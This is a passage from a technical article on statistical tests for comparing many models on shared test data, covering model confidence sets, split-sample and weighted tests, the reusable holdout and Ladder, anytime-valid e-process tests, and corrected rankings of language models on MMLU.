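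White's argument fails here because making an alternative worse can raise the second statistic. Kim repairs the test by first using the data to identify clearly worse alternatives, then calculating the cut-off accordingly. In any fixed situation, the repaired test's false positive rate falls to the nominal level or below as the sample grows. She also shows that this guarantee isn't uniform, meaning no single sample size is large enough for every situation.

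### Sets that contain the best model

These tests need a benchmark. Without one, a researcher can report a set of models that probably contains the best one. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* describes the goal as finding all the models whose risks are statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. Such a set is useful when the data are too noisy to identify a single winner.

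The best-known method is the Model Confidence Set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011. It starts with all the models and tests whether they have equal risks. If the test rejects, the method removes the model that looks worst and repeats the test on the rest until it doesn't reject. The remaining models form the set, which is supposed to contain every best model with 95 per cent probability.

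Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, report a gap in the proof. Its assumptions concern the test's error rates on groups of models fixed in advance, but the procedure applies the test to groups selected using the data. This is the same problem as choosing a winner on the test data. Kim and Ramdas believe the proof needs stronger assumptions, and they are unsure whether those hold in practice. They don't show that the method gives too many errors. In their simulations with 100 models, it rejected a true best model at most about 4 per cent of the time. With its default settings, it took over ten minutes on a problem that their basic method solved in a hundredth of a second.

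Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, tests each model separately. For model m, the null hypothesis is that no other trained model has a lower risk. With a single train-test split, the procedure is as follows:

1. On every test item, subtract each rival's loss from m's loss.
2. Calculate a z-value against each rival and keep the largest.
3. Centre and scale the differences, multiply all those on the same item by one fresh standard normal draw, and recalculate the largest value. Repeat many times.
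4. The p-value is the share of these simulated values that exceed the original one. Keep m in the set if its p-value is above 5 per cent.

Step 3 is another form of the maximum-statistic bootstrap, with random multipliers in place of resampled items.

Lei uses the set mainly to stop cross-validation from choosing models that are too complex. In the earlier example, the outcome has a true mean of 0, one model always predicts 0, and the other predicts the training average. The first model is always better, but the second has the lower test loss 35 per cent of the time when the training and test sets are equally large, and 45 per cent of the time when the training set is nine times as large as the test set. In large samples, the set contains the first model at least 95 per cent of the time, so a researcher who always takes the simplest model in the set rarely makes this mistake. But this rule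 also favours the simple model when a complex one is better and there is too little data to show it.

Kissel and Lei later developed theory for the version with several folds in *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison* (2022). Their theory excludes the degenerate case in which two models approach the same rule as quickly as two fitted averages do.

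### Comparing each model with the best of the rest

A model is among the best if its risk is no higher than that of its strongest rival, so one comparison would be enough if the researcher knew which rival that was. Using the same items to choose the rival and to test against it repeats the earlier error.

Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, first consider leaving out one item at a time. For each item, the researcher finds the strongest rival on all the other items, then compares the model with that rival on the item left out. This removes the bias, but the resulting statistic isn't normally distributed. When several rivals are tied, replacing one item has a probability of order 1/√n of changing which rival leads, which is high enough to make the normal approximation fail.

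They solve this by comparing the model's loss with a weighted average of its rivals' losses. Each rival's weight is proportional to exp(−λ × its mean loss on the other items). This weighting comes from differential privacy, the field that studies how to limit what a result reveals about any one data point. Suppose λ is 20 and two rivals trail the leading one by 0.01 and 0.2 standard deviations. The weights are 54, 45 and 1 per cent, and a small change in the data shifts them only slightly. The researcher averages the differences between the model's loss and the weighted loss, divides by the standard error, and keeps the model if the result is below 1.645.

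A larger λ puts more weight on the strongest rivals and so gives more power, but makes the weights less stable. The proof requires λ to grow more slowly than √n. In practice, Zhang and colleagues keep doubling λ until a check on the data shows the weights are too unstable. In simulations where all the models were tied, coverage fell below the intended level once λ exceeded about twice the value chosen this way.

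The main theorem also assumes bounded losses and a covariance matrix without near-zero eigenvalues, which rules out models that are almost copies of each other. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) repeats the original paper's warning that the covariance assumption can fail when one method is run with many similar settings. The method still did well in such a case, with 100 settings of the lasso and 160 test items. Its sets contained 14 settings on average, compared with 27 for Bonferroni. The method's software, CRAN's *Package {argminCS}*, needs only a table of losses with a row for each item and a column for each model.

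Kim and Ramdas return to the simplest repair, which is to split the items into two halves. They find the model's strongest rival on one half and run an ordinary one-sided test against that rival on the other. If the model is among the best, it has no more risk than any rival, so the test is valid even if the first step picks the wrong rival. A poor choice only reduces the test's power. One version picks the rival with the largest z instead of the largest lead, which helps when some models' scores are much noisier than others'. Cecil and Mentch, whose test for classes of models appeared earlier, build on the same approach.

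The number of models and the correlations between them don't affect the validity of this test. It only requires each pair to meet a condition slightly stronger than finite variance. For right-or-wrong scores and equal risks, 1/√(np) has to be small, where np is again the expected number of discordant items, so near-copies that disagree on only a few items are still a problem.

Kim and Ramdas also prove that no valid test can do much better in the worst case. A test can reliably exclude a model only if the model's excess risk over the best model is larger than about √(log c/n), where c is the number of nearly best models that the first step could confuse with the strongest rival. If there are only a few such models, the limit is about 1/√n, as in an ordinary comparison of two models.

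In the simulations with 100 models and 1,000 items, the split-sample test's false positive rate was never clearly above 5 per cent. The weighting method's rate was about 7 per cent when a few models were tied and the rest were far worse. The weighting method had more power than the split-sample test in that setting, but less in most others. Averaging the split-sample test over ten random splits recovered some of the power lost by splitting.

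Both papers also used two contests in which students trained classifiers for a statistics course. The table shows the average number of models each method kept in a 95 per cent set, according to Kim and Ramdas.

| Method | 2023: 44 models, 183 items | 2024: 39 models, 1,236 items |
|---|---|---|
| Model Confidence Set | 43 | 37 |
| Bonferroni | 41 | 30 |
| Bootstrap intervals for each model's rank | 38.6 | 28.7 |
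| Exponential weighting | 32.6 | 25.5 |
| Split-sample test, averaged over 50 splits | 17.4 | 19.9 |

Nobody knows which classifier was truly best, so we can't tell from the contests whether the smaller sets contain it. Even the smallest set has 17 models, because 183 items are too few to separate close competitors well. Zhang and colleagues also found that some models stayed in a set while others with lower test error were excluded. A model is easier to exclude when its errors closely match those of a better one, because the paired standard error is then small.

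The methods also give different guarantees when several models are tied for best. The Model Confidence Set is designed to include all of them together with 95 per cent probability. The weighting and split-sample methods include each one with 95 per cent probability, so they can leave out one or two of a large group. In a simulation by Kim and Ramdas with 20 tied models, the average set contained 19 of them, but the set contained all 20 only about 60 per cent of the time. To include them all, a researcher can divide the significance level by the total number of models. A less strict version uses half the data to estimate how many models could be the best and divides by that number instead. With five tied models, it included all of them about 96 per cent of the time.

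### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Bonferroni works when the laboratory can list its candidates in advance. If each candidate depends on earlier scores, the number of possible models is far too large for Bonferroni to work. Two methods published in 2015 reduce that number by revealing less about the scores.

The first is the reusable holdout of Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A program holds the test data and answers each request for a score as follows:

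1. It calculates the model's scores on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing one holdout item hardly changes the probability of any answer. An analyst therefore can't learn enough about particular items to fit them. The number of holdout items needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests and roughly with the square root of the budget, so an analyst can make a great many requests as long as few of them expose overfitting.

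In the researchers' demonstration, the labels were again random. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout set to choose features scored above 60 per cent on that same set. With the reusable holdout, the reported score stayed close to 50 per cent.

The second method is Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for competition leaderboards. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by at least a fixed step η, and it rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. This largely defeats the majority-vote attack, because even with no minimum step, only about seven of 400 random lists would set a new record.

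The guarantee comes from counting possible histories. The best loss can improve at most 1/η times, and recording when each improvement happened and what the new score was takes about log(k/η) for k submissions. The logarithm of the number of histories is therefore about (1/η) log(k/η), compared with roughly k log n when the leaderboard shows every score. The resulting error is about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)). A smaller η makes rounding more precise but allows more histories, and balancing the two gives an error of about

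(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it is large for ordinary test sets. With 400 submissions and 4,000 items, it is about 15 percentage points, ignoring constants. With a million items, it is still nearly 3 points. Performance in practice can be much better than this worst case.

Neither method is a significance test. A reusable holdout with a threshold of several points can't show whether one model is half a point better than another. Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that has no fixed step and requires a new model to beat the previous best by one paired standard error. An equally good model would pass that check by luck about 16 per cent of the time. The laboratory needs new test items to claim a real improvement after heavy reuse.

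### Tests that allow stopping at any time

The problem of repeated looks at a growing test set can be solved more completely. If the laboratory plans ten equally spaced looks at its two classifiers, it can use a cut-off of 2.56 instead of 1.96 each time, which lowers the false positive rate from 19 per cent to 5. If it wants to look whenever it likes, it needs a test that is valid at any stopping time.

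The earlier test that multiplies factors of 1 + λD_i has this property. Suppose the laboratory stops as soon as the product reaches 20. If the risks are equal, the product's expected value is still at most 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the laboratory continues. This result is called Ville's inequality. The laboratory may also change λ as it goes, provided it sets each value before seeing the next photograph.

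*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) develops such tests for forecasts that arrive one after another. The tests use e-processes, which are quantities like this product whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time under the null hypothesis. One divided by the largest value so far is a p-value that remains valid whenever the analyst stops. The paper also constructs confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that have a 95 per cent probability of all containing the true value.

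They estimate the average expected difference between the forecasters up to the present, so the method allows one forecaster's advantage to change over time. In one example, they compared forecasts from the news site FiveThirtyEight with those from the Las Vegas betting market for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. Both the confidence sequence and the e-processes showed that the betting market had been better on average.

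Allowing a test to stop at any time makes it less precise. For normally distributed differences with a known variance, a standard confidence sequence tuned for 1,000 items has a cut-off of about 3.03 at that sample size. Making it as narrow as an ordinary interval would take about 2.4 times as many items. The method also doesn't correct for the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the laboratory can apply Bonferroni and require a product of 200 instead of 20.

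### Two rankings of language models

A ranking compares every model with every other, so ranking nine models takes 36 comparisons. The 2026 paper on *evalci* reanalysed published scores for nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. It applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Correcting for only those eight would have been wrong, because the scores determined which models were neighbours.

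| Neighbouring models | Gap (points) | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |
| The other five pairs | 1.5 to 6.2 | 0.0036 |

The three equal p-values come from Holm's rule that an adjusted p-value can't be smaller than the one before it. The value of 0.0036 is the smallest that about 10,000 random shuffles can give with 36 comparisons.

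This result probably understates how many of the gaps are real. Only the average scores were public, so the analysis had to use an unpaired test, and the paper notes that a paired test could find more of the gaps significant. By the paired variance formula, a correlation of about 0.1 between the models' scores would make all three gaps significant, and Wang's typical correlation was about 0.5. The missing item-level results therefore matter more here than the correction for 36 comparisons.

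*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* compared item-level results for six models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. The models scored between 23.8 and 29.1 per cent. Paired tests found significant differences in five of the 15 pairs, and three remained significant after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. In the paper's simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19 per cent of the time, and Bonferroni reduced this to 4 per cent.

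The paper also fitted a mixed model, which treats each score as the sum of an average for the language model, a subject effect, a question effect and noise. With the question effect included, the standard error of a difference was 1.30 points, close to the paired test's 1.28. Without the question effect, the standard error was 1.57 points because the analysis lost most of the benefit of pairing.

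Two of the three differences were confirmed with the mixed model. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Tukey's method works like the maximum-statistic bootstrap but uses a formula for all pairs of means. For six models, its cut-off is 2.85, compared with 2.94 for Bonferroni. The third pair's z is about 2.93, so its difference would be significant under Tukey's method. Because the choice of correction can change the result, the researcher has to make it before seeing the results.

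The subject effect is the same for all six models, so it cancels out of every difference between them. If one model is unusually good at law questions and another at physics, their loss differences are correlated within subjects, and the mixed model doesn't account for this correlation. Clustered standard errors would, although 14 subjects are few for that method.
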